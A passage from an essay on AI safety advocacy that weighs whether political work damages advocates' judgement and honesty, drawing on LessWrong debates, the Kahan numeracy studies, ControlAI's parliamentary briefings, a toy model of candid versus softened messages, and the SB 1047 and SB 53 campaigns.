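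Their disagreement shows how hard it can be to tell which political positions the cause requires. Advocates have to decide which allies they need before they can tell which subjects to avoid. Regulating AI chips clearly doesn't require an opinion about the Middle East. But if safety advocates need the votes of people who fear for their jobs, as McCoy believes, they may also need a position on unemployment. Leicht would see taking that position as the start of the drift he warns against.

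## What political work does to judgement

Deciding which allies are worth a compromise takes good judgement, and according to premise 3, political work damages judgement. If so, the people who spend longest making these decisions will gradually get worse at them.

### Arguments as soldiers

Many AI safety advocates learned to distrust politics from Yudkowsky's essay *Politics is the Mind-Killer* (2007). He argues that our ancestors could die for being on the wrong side of a political argument, so people still argue about the minimum wage as though their lives depended on it. Once they have picked a side, he says, they support every argument for it, because criticising a bad one feels like betraying an ally. Yudkowsky thinks this happens even to scientists who weigh evidence fairly at work.

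Yudkowsky cites no research for any of this, and his practical advice is much narrower than his title. He wants people who teach reasoning to avoid examples from current politics. He complains about a standard puzzle in AI, which asks whether Richard Nixon was a pacifist, given that he was both a Quaker and a Republican. He thinks the puzzle distracts students and may make Republicans feel unwelcome in the course. He denies that he wants readers to be apolitical, and he calls politics an important subject to reason about. His later campaign for an international treaty is consistent with these views.

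Some LessWrong readers have worried that the title had more influence than the advice. People who doubted their own self-control could take the title as a reason not to think about politics at all, and so become bad at predicting what powerful people will do.

One-sided argument can also be useful. In court, each side has a lawyer, and nobody expects either lawyer to be impartial, because a judge or jury will decide. A lobbyist might be just as biased without doing much harm if somebody else in her organisation weighed the evidence and decided what she should ask for. The danger is greater when everyone in the organisation is a lobbyist.

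### A community of campaigners

In November 2022, Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, responded to a proposal by Larsen and colleagues that many alignment researchers should work on buying time. He predicted that a community that spent most of its time on something close to political advocacy "would very quickly go insane". He thought it much safer to organise people around shared standards of reasoning and shared questions.

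One of his reasons was that advocates can gain power by exaggerating or lying, so they will be tempted to do both. This drives away honest colleagues. It also muddles the advocates' own thinking, because people who keep describing alignment in whatever way impresses an audience may forget what they originally meant by it. He thought newcomers were especially vulnerable, since someone who spends her first few years persuading others has little opportunity to discover that she was wrong and more and more reason not to check. A movement with billions of dollars and thousands of talented young people also attracts outsiders who want to use the money and people for something else, and its members need to think clearly to notice when this happens.

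Habryka thought people could overcome the problems, and he counted this work among his own best options.

The field can most easily spare recent fellows from research, but they are newcomers, so he would expect advocacy to harm their judgement most.

### Why not trade a little honesty for power?

Another reader asked Habryka why, if the world is at stake, people shouldn't sacrifice a little integrity to win political power and go back to being scrupulous afterwards.

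Habryka answered that advocates will need sound judgement most when events become chaotic. He expected AI to disrupt the world at least as much as the COVID-19 pandemic had, and he thought his own community had noticed the danger of the pandemic early but then locked down too strictly and for too long. He added that someone still has to solve the alignment problem, and that he had seen clever people drift away from it into making AI more capable, with elaborate reasons why this was fine.

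He also doubted that anyone would go back to being scrupulous. He cited a story about Gandhi and a murder pill, which Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, developed in a 2012 essay on slippery slopes. Gandhi would refuse a pill that made him want to kill people, because he doesn't want anyone to die. But if someone offers him a million dollars to take a pill that makes him only 1% less reluctant to kill, he accepts, because he could do a great deal of good with the money. He is then slightly less opposed to murder when he considers a second pill, so he accepts it more readily. He never wants to stop, and if each pill removes 1% of his remaining reluctance, he will have about 37% of it left after a hundred pills.

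Similarly, an advocate who exaggerates once may come to mind exaggeration a little less. But the story depends on the loss going unnoticed, and real people sometimes feel ashamed or get caught, and become more careful. Alexander's remedy was for Gandhi to commit in advance to a limit, such as five pills, while he still cared.

Another reader argued, more practically, that a reputation for integrity is itself a way of gaining power, because people who hand out power mainly want to know whether the recipient will abuse it. Someone objected that they can only judge whether the recipient will be *caught* abusing it, and that a corrupt organisation may prefer corrupt recruits. The reader replied that he could usually tell who really cared about keeping their word, because pretending all the time is exhausting. That may work among colleagues who have known one another for years, but it is a weaker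 reason for honesty in a capital where an advocate meets an official twice a year, or where the official values loyalty more than integrity.

Habryka's examples of bad judgement come from outside political work. The people who stayed in lockdown too long belonged to a community organised around careful reasoning, and those who drifted into making AI more capable were researchers. He may be right that advocacy is worse for judgement, but his examples suggest that judgement can fail badly without advocacy.

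### Politics and arithmetic

The best-known experiment on political bias and numerical skill comes from Dan Kahan and colleagues, in *Motivated Numeracy and Enlightened Self-Government* (2013). They first tested how well 1,111 American adults handled numbers. Then they gave each person the results of a fictional study. One version was about a skin cream:

| | Rash got better | Rash got worse |
|---|---|---|
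| Patients who used the cream | 223 | 75 |
| Patients who did not | 107 | 21 |

The rash improved in 75% of the patients who used the cream and 84% of those who didn't, so the correct answer is that users did worse. At first glance the cream seems to work, because the largest number in the table is 223. As expected, people who were good with numbers got the answer right more often.

Other participants saw the same four numbers presented as results from a study of whether cities that banned carrying concealed handguns had more or less crime. The researchers swapped the column headings for half of the participants, so the correct answer sometimes suited conservatives and sometimes suited liberals. Numerate partisans were 45 percentage points more likely to find the correct answer when it suited their politics than when it didn't. For less numerate partisans, the difference was 25 points.

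Kahan and his colleagues suggested that people who can do the arithmetic do it only when they dislike the answer that first seems right. If so, that would be worrying for technically minded advocates, because the skill that makes them good researchers would also help them fool themselves.

That part of the result may not be reliable. Ballarini and Sloman failed to reproduce it in 2017. Kahan and Ellen Peters replied in *Rumors of the 'Nonreplication' of the 'Motivated Numeracy Effect' Are Greatly Exaggerated* that they had reproduced it. Then Stagnaro, Tappin and Rand (2023) tested a large, representative sample of Americans and found no association between numerical ability and politically motivated reasoning. So it is doubtful that numerate people are more biased than others, but these studies also give them little reason to think they are less biased.

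The experiments are weaker evidence for premise 3 than they seem. Kahan's participants were ordinary members of the public who had political loyalties but didn't do political work. A researcher who never visits Congress could make the same mistakes about guns. To show that political work damages judgement, someone would have to follow people before and after they became lobbyists, and compare them with similar people who didn't. The experiments suggest that party loyalty is dangerous, which supports keeping AI safety nonpartisan, but they don't show that a full-time campaigner without party loyalties would reason worse than a scientist.

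### Researchers and AI companies

Premise 3 is a reason to choose research over politics only if research damages judgement less. Many technical safety researchers work for AI companies, and Ngo, who used to be one of these researchers, now believes the companies captured much of the field.

In *What just happened?* (2026), he argues that alignment researchers did much of the work that made AI more powerful. One of his examples is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people compare a model's answers and engineers train the model to give the kind those people prefer. Alignment researchers such as Paul Christiano saw RLHF as a step towards supervising much stronger systems, but it also made chatbots far more pleasant to use. OpenAI reported that its evaluators preferred a model trained this way to one more than a hundred times larger trained only on example answers.

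Ngo tells similar stories about other projects. OpenAI built a system that could search the web, and several safety researchers joined the project because they thought a model that could look things up would be more honest. That system became the direct predecessor of ChatGPT. At DeepMind, a safety researcher who had come from OpenAI started the company's first large language model. Anthropic's first paper described building a general assistant to have something to align.

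People justified much of this work by saying that it would prevent an "overhang", in which unused chips or ideas pile up while researchers hold back, and progress later comes in a dangerous jump. Ngo objects that each person assumed something else would limit progress, and sped up whichever part they worked on. People can use this argument to excuse almost anything, because nobody can observe what would have happened if they had held back.

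Ngo's most useful evidence is about himself. He joined OpenAI partly for the prestige. He had once voted down a LessWrong post that criticised the field's closeness to AI companies, because he feared alienating OpenAI, and he was horrified to rediscover this years later. Altman told him that faster progress on algorithms would make AI safer by reducing an overhang of chips. Ngo avoided doubting Altman's sincerity until he heard that Altman planned to raise enormous sums for new chip factories, which would have increased the supply.

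When Christiano joined OpenAI's board in September 2026, Ngo wrote that fear of OpenAI's executives had governed many of his own actions at the company. He added that when the previous board tried to dismiss Altman, several senior safety researchers pushed to bring him back because they feared losing influence. Ngo also gave up his membership of Constellation, a shared office for safety organisations, because he thought Christiano's views had shaped its strategy more than anyone else's.

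Some of this is open to dispute. Christiano doesn't think RLHF mattered much to ChatGPT, and says training on good example conversations would have had a very similar effect. One researcher told Ngo that the comparison with the larger model probably made the smaller one look better than it was, because OpenAI had trained it to please those same evaluators. Ngo has also withdrawn an accusation about what Amodei was unwilling to keep unpublished, which is a reason for some caution about his account of other people's motives.

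A commenter on the previous post in the series, also called *What just happened?*, offered a simpler explanation: making AI more capable was much easier than aligning it, so even people who sensibly tried to do both would mostly have made it more capable. This could explain the field's results without anyone having reasoned badly, but not why Ngo and his colleagues were afraid to criticise their employer.

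Ngo doesn't recommend politics as a healthier alternative. *Did the alignment community underestimate its power* quotes him listing efforts to make the American government take advanced AI much more seriously among the strategies likely to repeat old mistakes. He is more enthusiastic about campaigners for a pause than about the rest of the field because he thinks they have more courage. But he doubts that they think clearly enough about politics to avoid strategies that would concentrate power. When PauseAI criticised the leaders of PauseAI US, partly by arguing that attacking someone's character conflicts with nonviolence, Ngo called that idea absurd and said it cast doubt on PauseAI's other reasoning.

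Ngo's description of OpenAI closely resembles what Habryka feared from advocacy. People wanted influence, needed powerful people's goodwill to keep it, and stopped noticing facts that might have lost them that goodwill. This could happen to a lobbyist who depends on a senator, but is less likely with an academic who has a secure post, or a protester whom executives wouldn't meet anyway. However, a protester has to please her supporters, who may not want to hear that an AI company has done something right. How much a job distorts judgement probably depends more on whose goodwill the person needs than on whether the work is political.

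Research has one advantage over political work, because a failed test is harder to explain away than a failed bill. A scientist who claims she can detect when a model is lying can test that claim, whereas a lobbyist whose bill fails can blame the timing. But experiments don't test a researcher's belief that working for an AI company makes the world safer, which is the belief Ngo thinks people got wrong.

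### Protecting judgement in either job

Ngo suggests that people should state publicly which beliefs their decisions depend on, and say so when those beliefs change. He argues that if Amodei had publicly promised that Anthropic wouldn't push AI's capabilities forward, the company's staff and supporters could have responded when it began to do so. A lobbyist could do something similar by listing, before negotiations start, the concessions that would make a bill not worth supporting, and giving the list to a colleague who isn't involved. Like Gandhi when he sets his limit of five pills, the lobbyist would not yet have started compromising.

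He also advises people to choose as though many others will make the same choice. A researcher may think joining a reckless company would do slightly more good than harm. She is less likely to think so if she imagines two hundred colleagues joining for the same reason.

Commenters disagreed about whether fixed rules protect people better than weighing consequences each time. One argued that a community's rules are hard to change once adopted, whereas someone who weighs consequences can always find new evidence that she should take the prestigious job. Another pointed out that people can just as easily choose a convenient rule, or a convenient interpretation of one. People who agree that integrity is vital, for example, may still disagree about whether it forbids misleading silence as well as lies. A specific rule, such as never taking money from an AI company, leaves much less room for interpretation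 than a general promise to be honest.

Jan Kulveit, who leads a small research group, thought Ngo was asking too much of people. In early 2023 his group saw several ways to make language models more capable, such as letting them write down intermediate steps. It kept quiet about them and worked on theory instead. Hardly anyone gives credit for work a group chose not to do, and his group later had trouble keeping staff and finding money. Kulveit believes that most people in this position find their beliefs shifting until the rewarding choice seems right, rather than knowingly choosing money over safety. He adds that "high intelligence is not protective", because clever people produce cleverer justifications.

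He would rather change the rewards than rely on self-sacrifice. Funders could help by supporting people who turn down work at AI companies, and by paying lobbyists for long enough that they can afford to report a failed campaign. An organisation could also borrow from Kahan's experiment when its analysts study the effects of a law, by hiding which column shows the result it hopes for until they have done the arithmetic. They would then work out the answer before knowing whether they like it.

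## Candid and softened messages

An analyst who has honestly worked out what a law would do still has to persuade legislators to pass it. According to Premise 3, political work damages honesty as well as judgement, and the damage seems most likely to happen during that persuasion. Many safety advocates believe something about AI that sounds absurd to most people at first, so they have a strong reason to soften it.

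### From lying to asking for less

Suppose an adviser, Clara, thinks there is a 20% chance that superintelligence will kill everyone, and she wants a treaty that stops companies from building it. She meets a senator, mentions only cyberattacks, and asks him to support compulsory security tests. She does believe that AI makes cyberattacks worse and that the tests would help. Is she being dishonest?

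She hasn't lied, if lying means saying something you believe is false to make someone else believe it. She would be lying if the senator asked whether a cyberattack was the worst thing AI could do and she said yes.

She may still have misled him by leaving something out. A reader of the AI Alignment Forum gave the example of taking an iron supplement once a week. If he doesn't mention it, people will wrongly assume that he takes none, but he isn't deceiving them, because nobody expects him to bring it up. The reader was drawing on the philosopher Paul Grice, who thought that people in a conversation expect one another to give as much information as its purpose requires. If the senator asked for a briefing on cybersecurity, he will infer nothing from Clara's silence about extinction, but if he asked what worries her most about AI, he will conclude that it is cyberattacks. She will then have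 misled him, even though everything she said was true.

Emphasis is harder to judge. Suppose Clara spends 25 minutes on cyberattacks and two on losing control of AI. The senator has heard of both dangers, but he may infer from the time she spent on each how much it worries her. She could prevent this by telling him that she is focusing on cyberattacks because they are the danger his committee can do something about this year, not because they worry her most.

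She could also frame her greatest fear to suit him. If he sits on the armed services committee, she might describe an AI system that nobody can control as a threat to national security. She believes this, so she is giving him a true reason that he cares about. It would be deceptive to tell a Republican that she is mainly worried about China and a Democrat that she is mainly worried about billionaires, because at least one of them would be wrong about her motives.

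Finally, Clara asks for less than she wants. Negotiators do this constantly, and hardly anyone calls it lying. Another reader compared it to campaigning for partial cuts in nuclear weapons without adding that world peace would be better. But everyone already knows those campaigners would prefer world peace, and the senator probably doesn't know that Clara wants a treaty. If he leaves thinking that security tests would satisfy her, she has misled him about her aims.

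Some researchers would call all the misleading versions dishonest. According to Chicago Booth, the University of Chicago's business school, Huppert and Levine define dishonesty as communicating in a way that gives others false beliefs, which can include dodging a question. Clara can test her message by asking whether the senator would feel cheated if he later read her private notes.

People can disagree about a real case even with a recording of it. At a Senate hearing in 2023, Senator Gary Peters asked three witnesses about predictions of catastrophe from AI that matches human abilities, and how soon such AI might matter. The first two more or less dismissed the possibility of catastrophe. Jason Matheny, head of the research organisation RAND, said he didn't know. He then recommended outside audits and controls on large amounts of computing power, which he thought would be worthwhile whether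 such AI was near or far.

One LessWrong reader thought this answer gave a false impression of what Matheny believed. Another thought the question was mainly about timing and that Matheny was expressing ordinary uncertainty. A third thought he had avoided the question, and called this hiding rather than lying. All three were guessing at his private opinion, and someone can take a danger seriously without having any idea how likely it is.

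### The case for bluntness

MIRI (2024) defended its bluntness in *MIRI 2024 Communications Strategy*. By then it wanted major powers to shut down development of the most advanced AI worldwide. Several people had advised it to be more diplomatic and to stay within the Overton window, the range of ideas people can propose without seeming extreme. MIRI gave three reasons for rejecting this advice.

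MIRI's first reason for being blunt was that many other organisations already build coalitions and bargain. It says that many of their staff agree with MIRI in private but give the public a diluted version of their views, so hardly anyone presents those views in full. This is a good reason for some advocates to be blunt, but if all of them were, nobody would be left to bargain.

MIRI also thinks, without offering evidence, that audiences are numb to ordinary political talk and know when somebody is manipulating them. Chicago Booth cites a 2025 Pew survey of 25 countries in which nearly half of respondents said that few or none of their elected officials were honest. A plain speaker might stand out among them. But voters did elect those officials, so they evidently don't always punish politicians they consider dishonest.

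The third reason, which MIRI considers probably the most important, is that a softened message can't motivate a drastic measure. Policymakers are used to trading concessions, and MIRI fears that they will bargain any AI law down to something useless unless they understand that their own children are in danger. This is persuasive if the goal is a worldwide shutdown, since a senator who has heard only about cyberattacks has no reason to support one. It is much less persuasive for a law that makes companies publish their safety plans, which the senator might support without thinking about extinction.

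MIRI accepts that officials may at first discount what it says or stop inviting it. Its standards also slow its publishing. A former teacher who joined its communications team wrote in *Communications in Hard Mode (My new job at MIRI)* that the team published disappointingly little for six months because it was so anxious to be accurate.

MIRI sometimes asks for less than it wants, but it does so openly. It asks governments and AI companies to prepare an "off-switch", meaning the controls on computing power and the procedures they would need to halt dangerous AI development if they decided to. An official can support these preparations without agreeing that it is time to halt, and he knows that MIRI hopes he will eventually use them.

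### Is softening a form of lying?

Connor Leahy and Gabriel Alfour, in *Lying is Cowardice, not Strategy* (2023), are much harsher about people who hold back. Both worked at Conjecture, an AI company that Leahy ran. They say they kept meeting people who privately thought progress towards human-level AI should stop, but considered this infeasible and publicly supported something milder to be taken seriously. Leahy and Alfour call this lying, whatever the motive, because it predictably leads others to believe something false.

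Leahy and Alfour also think that softening one's message is self-defeating. Suppose a hundred respected researchers all want AI development to stop, but each keeps quiet for fear of looking extreme. Anyone who speaks up will then look extreme, which confirms the fears of the rest. Leahy and Alfour say this happened to them. People told them that most of the AI safety community disagreed with them, and cited its support for "responsible scaling policies", in which a company sets out the safeguards it must have before it builds more powerful models. ARC, a research group founded by Paul Christiano, had called such policies a pragmatic middle ground between a moratorium and doing nothing.

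Leahy and Alfour assume that the people they criticise secretly agree with them, and some of those people don't. One critic gave his own rough estimates of the chance of catastrophe:

| What governments do | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|
| Overall estimate | 35% |
| The US president orders a pause in training larger models in 2024 | 25% |
| Congress creates a good regulator that enforces something like responsible scaling policies | 5% |
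| All major countries pause AI progress, including chip-making, for more than ten years | 3% |

He warned that he hadn't thought hard about the figures, but someone who believed them could sincerely prefer a good regulator to an American pause. By his estimate, the regulator would also provide most of the benefit of a worldwide pause. In reply to the essay, Christiano said he had never hidden his views. He often said that the risk would be lower if the world built AI later and more slowly, and he usually added that this would be costly and politically difficult.

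Another critic distinguished being candid about a danger from being candid about a remedy. He thought scientists had helped by saying publicly that climate change was real, but that pressure on them to endorse shrinking the economy had done harm. By his standard, Clara should tell the senator that AI may kill everyone but needn't volunteer that she wants a treaty. This seems reasonable if she is an expert on AI and not on treaties. But if she came to ask for the senator's vote, he has more reason to want to know where she hopes it will lead.

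An ARC employee objected to the accusation of bad faith itself. He argued that once you treat somebody's words as a calculated move, you can't take their arguments at face value, and finding out the truth together becomes almost impossible.

Alfour softened his position somewhat in a follow-up, *On Lies and Liars*. He defines a lie as "anti-information", which predictably makes people more wrong about the world or about what the speaker believes. He accepts that lies are sometimes justified, for example to protect a friend from a murderer, and that people can lie by accident. He argues that even a sincere person can lie regularly, if she repeats convenient arguments that her organisation worked out long before she joined.

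This definition is good for deciding whom to trust, since a listener is misinformed either way, but worse for deciding whom to blame, because most people hear "liar" as an accusation about intentions. Alfour's practical advice, which doesn't depend on the word, is to ask people increasingly concrete questions and to move important conversations into public, where it is much harder to tell different people different things.

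Campaigners for candour have not always been open about themselves. In October 2023 the campaign group ControlAI sent a truck round London's Parliament Square showing a video of Christiano estimating the chance of an AI takeover and a slogan attacking responsible scaling. An ARC employee complained that nobody could tell from ControlAI's website who was behind the group. The group then added that its director was Andrea Miotti, who also worked at Conjecture. Leahy is now ControlAI's director in the United States.

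A researcher at an AI company may agree with Leahy and Alfour and still not want to resign. *Safety researchers should take a public stance* (2025) suggests she could say openly that a saner world would agree not to build such dangerous systems until people know how to do it safely, and that she will cooperate if enough others do but will otherwise try to win. Many people would dislike the second part, but nobody would mistake her work for a sign that she thinks the race is safe.

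### Why people hold back

Eli Tyre, a LessWrong writer, talked to several people in AI policy while evaluating a grant. In a comment on Leahy and Gabe's essay, he describes people much like Clara. They tell officials that AI could help somebody design a biological weapon, which they believe, but don't mention the risk of an AI takeover, which he guesses worries them more.

Tyre doesn't consider this lying, since people in politics normally leave many of their beliefs unsaid. He would call it lying if an official asked an adviser directly about a takeover and she implied that the risk was lower than she thought. But the silence still bothers him, because advisers who expect AI to transform the world within a few years are protecting their credibility by withholding a warning from the people who could act on it.

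Tyre found that they also put pressure on one another. Suppose some newcomers arrive in Washington and propose a licensing law without knowing which politicians could support it. The congressional staff listen politely, then laugh about the meeting afterward. Six months later, an experienced group proposes nearly the same law, but the staff already think it's a foolish idea. Tyre believes this happens, so experienced people have good reason to worry about newcomers. But he thinks the worry also leads everyone to say the same safe things. He suspects that the field has helped keep the Overton window where it is by trying so hard to stay inside it.

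He admits he has far less experience of government than the people he criticises. He had also heard second-hand that somebody in Washington lost standing for revealing a serious concern about superintelligence. One organisation he spoke to took the opposite approach, and wanted a new advocacy group not to coordinate messages with it.

Jess Whittlestone, an adviser at the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, shows how advocates can appeal to politicians' existing aims without misleading them. In the Transformer article, she gives three examples of proposals that also serve those aims. A government that cares about growth might pay for AI that speeds up vaccine development, which would also help against an engineered plague. One that cares about innovation might want an institute that tracks what new models can do. Almost any government would want to prepare for AI-assisted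 attacks on its power grid, and the preparations would help it notice early signs of something worse.

She rejects promoting safety measures under false pretences. This rules out a vaccine programme that Clara knows will produce no vaccines. It doesn't settle whether Clara must tell the minister that she cares about a real programme mainly because of extinction risk. If the programme is as good as she says, the minister loses little by not knowing. But the method works only for measures that also serve another aim, and it is hard to see what else a politician would gain from a treaty that halted AI development.

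The LessWrong commenter who thought that politics requires some deception made a subtler argument later in the same discussion, under *Why does LW not put much more focus on AI governance*. He argued that nobody can tell the whole truth, so every speaker chooses which parts to convey, and a sensible one chooses parts that the listener is ready for. He suspected that even advocates of a moratorium do this by talking about an enemy that all humanity shares and avoiding the more divisive question of whose values a superintelligence should serve if people learn to control it.

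The commenter is right that Clara has to select what to say, but she can base her selection on what the senator needs to know or on what will win his vote. The commenter also acknowledged that outsiders who see advocates avoiding a subject tend to assume a sinister reason, and that advocates have less control over what people ask them as they become more prominent.

### What happened when advocates were candid

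The most extensive evidence comes from ControlAI's campaign in Britain. The group began briefing parliamentarians in late 2024, mostly by writing to people it didn't know, and asked each to support a short public statement.

| By | Meetings | Parliamentarians who had signed |
|---|---|---|
| Spring 2025 | About 60 | 20 |
| February 2026 | 140 introductory briefings | More than 100 |
| 5 May 2026 | More than 160 | 125 |
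| 30 July 2026 | Not reported | More than 125 |

The first row comes from Alfour, via the LessWrong post. The February figures come from *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*, by Leticia García Martínez, who runs the briefings. The May figures come from *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach*, by lgonza and a co-author, and the July count comes from Fortune (2026).

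Before the campaign started, staffers and members of Parliament told García Martínez that nobody would sign a statement containing the word "extinction". They were wrong, and this is probably the campaign's most useful result. It gives advisers who avoid mentioning extinction reason to doubt their assumption that it will end the conversation.

The success rate is harder to interpret. lgonza and the co-author report that about 48.5% of politicians who hadn't already signed did so after a meeting. If that rate applied to 160 meetings, it would account for about 78 signatures, and the other 47 or so would have come from people who didn't need a meeting to persuade them. Politicians who accept a 45-minute briefing on AI are also likely to be more interested than those who ignore the invitation. The two writers disclose that they belong to a group that collaborates with ControlAI, which commented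 on their draft.

Signing doesn't require much commitment either, though it requires more than telling an adviser that the meeting was interesting. García Martínez sensibly relies on signatures because parliamentarians are too polite to criticise a briefing to her face. But signatories don't have to vote against their party or give up anything they want. García Martínez found the first ten signatures the hardest to get, and after 40 or 50, existing supporters began to introduce their colleagues. Some later supporters may have signed largely because people they trusted already had.

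The statement is also milder than ControlAI's aims, because it doesn't mention the ban on superintelligence that ControlAI wants. It notes that Nobel Prize winners, AI scientists and heads of AI companies have called for the world to reduce the risk of extinction from AI, which is true whatever the signatory thinks of the risk. It adds that superintelligent systems would compromise national and global security, and asks the government to keep its promise to regulate the most powerful systems. García Martínez writes that her team concentrated more on a ban once parliamentarians understood the problem better.

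ControlAI has shown that politicians will sign a candid description of the danger together with a modest request, but not how many would sign a call for a ban at the first meeting. Its approach resembles MIRI's off-switch if the briefings make clear that a ban is the eventual aim, and is closer to what Leahy and Alfour condemned if they don't.

In an earlier account, *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*, García Martínez advises against simply asserting that AI might cause extinction, because an unknown campaigner then has to prove it. Instead, she hands politicians the 2023 extinction statement and lets them read the signatures. The message is just as alarming, but it comes from people with more authority. She gives every party the same message, and says that anyone who changes it will lose people's trust when those people compare what they were told.

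Akash Wasil, who had co-proposed that alignment researchers buy time, took a gentler approach in Washington. *Speaking to Congressional staffers about AI risk* describes his 50 to 70 meetings in May and June 2023. He explained in the comments that he typically included superintelligence and losing control of AI in a longer list of dangers rather than emphasising them.

The staff seemed curious and open-minded to Wasil, and he concluded that the Overton window in Washington was extremely wide. A reader who had worked there since 2018 doubted this, partly because congressional offices hire people who are good at pretending to listen. Wasil claimed only to have made staff think more about AI and give it higher priority. He later favoured emphasising sudden jumps in AI ability and AI that automates AI research, and thought officials had become more willing to hear about them.

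His experience shows that an adviser can put a frightening possibility in the middle of a list and still be listened to. That is more honest than leaving it out, and Clara could easily do the same. We can't tell from his experience whether a blunter message would have worked better in 2023, because he never tried one on a comparable group. ChatGPT was also only six months old, so staff may have welcomed anyone who could explain it.

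MIRI later tried a blunt message on a much larger audience. Its 2024 strategy included a short book for general readers, and Yudkowsky and Soares's *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* became a New York Times bestseller. This shows that a candid message can find readers, but sales don't show how many of them it persuaded or how many officials it put off.

A proper test would randomly assign similar legislators to hear a candid or a softened message, then reveal the speaker's full opinion to half of those who heard the softened one. The experiments on scientists' credibility randomised the message but left out the second step, which matters because the case against softening depends largely on what happens when listeners learn the speaker's full opinion.

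### How likely must exposure be?

Suppose Clara can give one of two messages to 100 legislators. If she tells them everything she believes and asks for a treaty, 20 will support her. If she talks only about cyberattacks and asks for security tests, 50 will support her. But if those 50 then find out what she really thinks, 45 will feel tricked and withdraw their support, leaving her with 5.

Let *q* be the probability that they find out. The softened message wins 50 supporters with probability 1 − *q* and 5 with probability *q*, so on average it wins

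50(1 − *q*) + 5*q* = 50 − 45*q*.

This is less than 20 when *q* is more than 2/3. So if supporters are all that matter, Clara should be candid only when exposure is quite likely.

However, someone who supports a treaty may be worth more to her than someone who supports security tests. If each supporter of the softer request is worth half as much, the softened message is worth 25 − 22.5*q*, and candour is better when *q* is more than about 0.22. If each is worth less than 0.4 as much, candour is better even if nobody finds out, because the softened message is then worth less than 50 × 0.4 = 20, the value of the candid one. MIRI, which thinks that nothing less than a worldwide shutdown will prevent extinction, would presumably put this ratio close to zero. Someone who thinks that security tests would remove most of the danger might put it close to one. Much of the dispute about honesty as a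 strategy therefore depends on how much good modest laws would do.

*q* also depends on how many meetings Clara holds. If each meeting carries an independent 2% chance of exposure, perhaps because somebody asks the wrong question or remembers an old blog post, her total chance of exposure passes two thirds after 55 meetings. Wasil held about that many in two months. An advocate with a long public record would face a higher risk, since a hostile lobbyist can search for her name.

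Clara could also say what she fears and ask only for the tests. Suppose this wins 35 legislators. She would be hiding nothing that anyone could expose, so if a supporter of the tests is worth as much as a supporter of the treaty, this option beats the softened message whenever *q* is above 1/3 and beats the fully candid request at any *q*. The 35 is invented, like the other figures, but ControlAI's signatures suggest this option deserves more attention than the usual choice between a treaty and silence.

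Counting supporters ignores how legislatures work. If a bill needs 40 votes, 20 supporters can't pass it, so Clara might reasonably gamble on the softened message. But if she first needs a few people who will raise the subject in every debate, 20 who understand it may be more useful than 50 who have agreed to something minor. The count also leaves out opposition, since some of the legislators she fails to win may start organising against a treaty once they hear about it.

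The 20 may also grow when respected colleagues sign, as García Martínez found, or after an accident makes Clara's warning look sensible. If she never gave the warning, she can't point to it afterwards. Tyre thought people who lose credibility for making a prediction might earn it back when the prediction starts to come true, though he wasn't sure politics works that way.

Clara's choice also affects other advocates. If the senator finds out that she misled him, he may distrust the next AI safety adviser, however honest she is. If Clara is candid and he thinks she is a crank, the next adviser also suffers. And if Clara says nothing about extinction, an adviser who does mention it will seem more eccentric, because the senator will remember that the last expert worried only about cyberattacks.

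Clara may also be wrong about AI. If she tells the senator why she expects a catastrophe, he can ask another expert to check her reasoning. If she mentions only cyberattacks, he may support a plan whose main assumption nobody outside her circle has examined.

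## What full-time political work has achieved

In the autumn of 1945, some of the scientists who had built the atomic bomb left their laboratories to warn and lobby Congress, and they won part of what they wanted.

### The atomic scientists

Soon after the Second World War ended, the War Department had the May–Johnson bill ready. It would have put atomic energy, including research, under a part-time commission that serving military officers could join, and it would have allowed prison sentences for people who broke the commission's secrecy rules. A House committee held one day of hearings, then added a second after scientists protested. Researchers from Chicago, Oak Ridge and Los Alamos formed what soon became the Federation of American Scientists. They explained nuclear physics to legislators, recruited churches and unions, and helped Senator Brien McMahon with a rival bill. President Truman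 signed McMahon's bill in August 1946, and a civilian commission took over the following January.

The scientists wanted more freedom for science, but their campaign ended in a highly coercive law, and they had to accept much that they disliked. After news broke of a Soviet spy ring in Canada, the Senate gave the armed forces a formal liaison committee and tightened the rules on secrecy. The final law made information about atomic weapons secret automatically, whoever discovered it, and allowed the death penalty for some people who passed it on. It also gave the government a monopoly on the material that fuels bombs.

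Many of them cared even more about international control, but they failed to achieve it. Robert Oppenheimer, who had directed Los Alamos, was a main author of a 1946 report proposing that an international agency own the most dangerous parts of the industry. Bernard Baruch, who presented the American plan to the United Nations that June, added penalties that no country could veto. The Soviet Union wanted the United States to give up its bombs first. The talks were deadlocked by the end of the year, and the Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949.

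The domestic campaign needed a majority in Congress, whose members the scientists could meet, while the international one needed the agreement of Stalin, whom they couldn't meet and who was already building a bomb. The episode is therefore encouraging for advocates who want a national law and discouraging for those who want a treaty. AI advocates also have a harder case to make than the scientists did, since nobody in 1945 doubted that the bomb worked. The scientists had help from senators and eventually from Truman, but they probably deserve much of the credit for stopping the May–Johnson bill, which was moving fast with the administration's support until they objected.

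The episode also bears on premise 1. William Higinbotham, who had led the electronics group at Los Alamos, became the federation's first chairman and worked in Washington. After about two years of full-time political work, he returned to research in 1947 at Brookhaven National Laboratory.

### What California's advocates gave up

The nearest AI equivalent began in February 2024, when California State Senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047. Three advocacy groups sponsored it, including Encode and the political arm of the Center for AI Safety, whose director, Dan Hendrycks, is a machine learning researcher. OpenAI, Google, Meta and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz opposed the bill, as did Nancy Pelosi and several other Democrats in Congress. Critics accused Hendrycks of a conflict of interest because he had co-founded a company that tests AI systems, and he gave up his stake.

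Wiener weakened the bill that August, partly in response to a letter from Anthropic. He dropped a proposed state agency and criminal penalties for lying to it, and he limited the attorney general's power to sue before any harm had occurred. Anthropic then said its benefits probably outweighed its costs. The legislature passed the bill, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024. He objected that it singled out the largest and most expensive models, though smaller ones might be just as dangerous, and he asked a group of experts for advice. Wiener then wrote SB 53, which drew on the experts' report, and Newsom signed it exactly a year after the veto.

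| | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53 (law) |
|---|---|---|
| Safety plan | Developer must publish one and follow it | Developer must publish one and follow it |
| Duty to prevent catastrophe | Reasonable care, and no release if the risk is unreasonable | None beyond the developer's own plan |
| Ability to shut the model down | Required | Not required |
| Outside audit | Every year from 2026 | Not required |
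| Serious incidents | Report within 72 hours | Report within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
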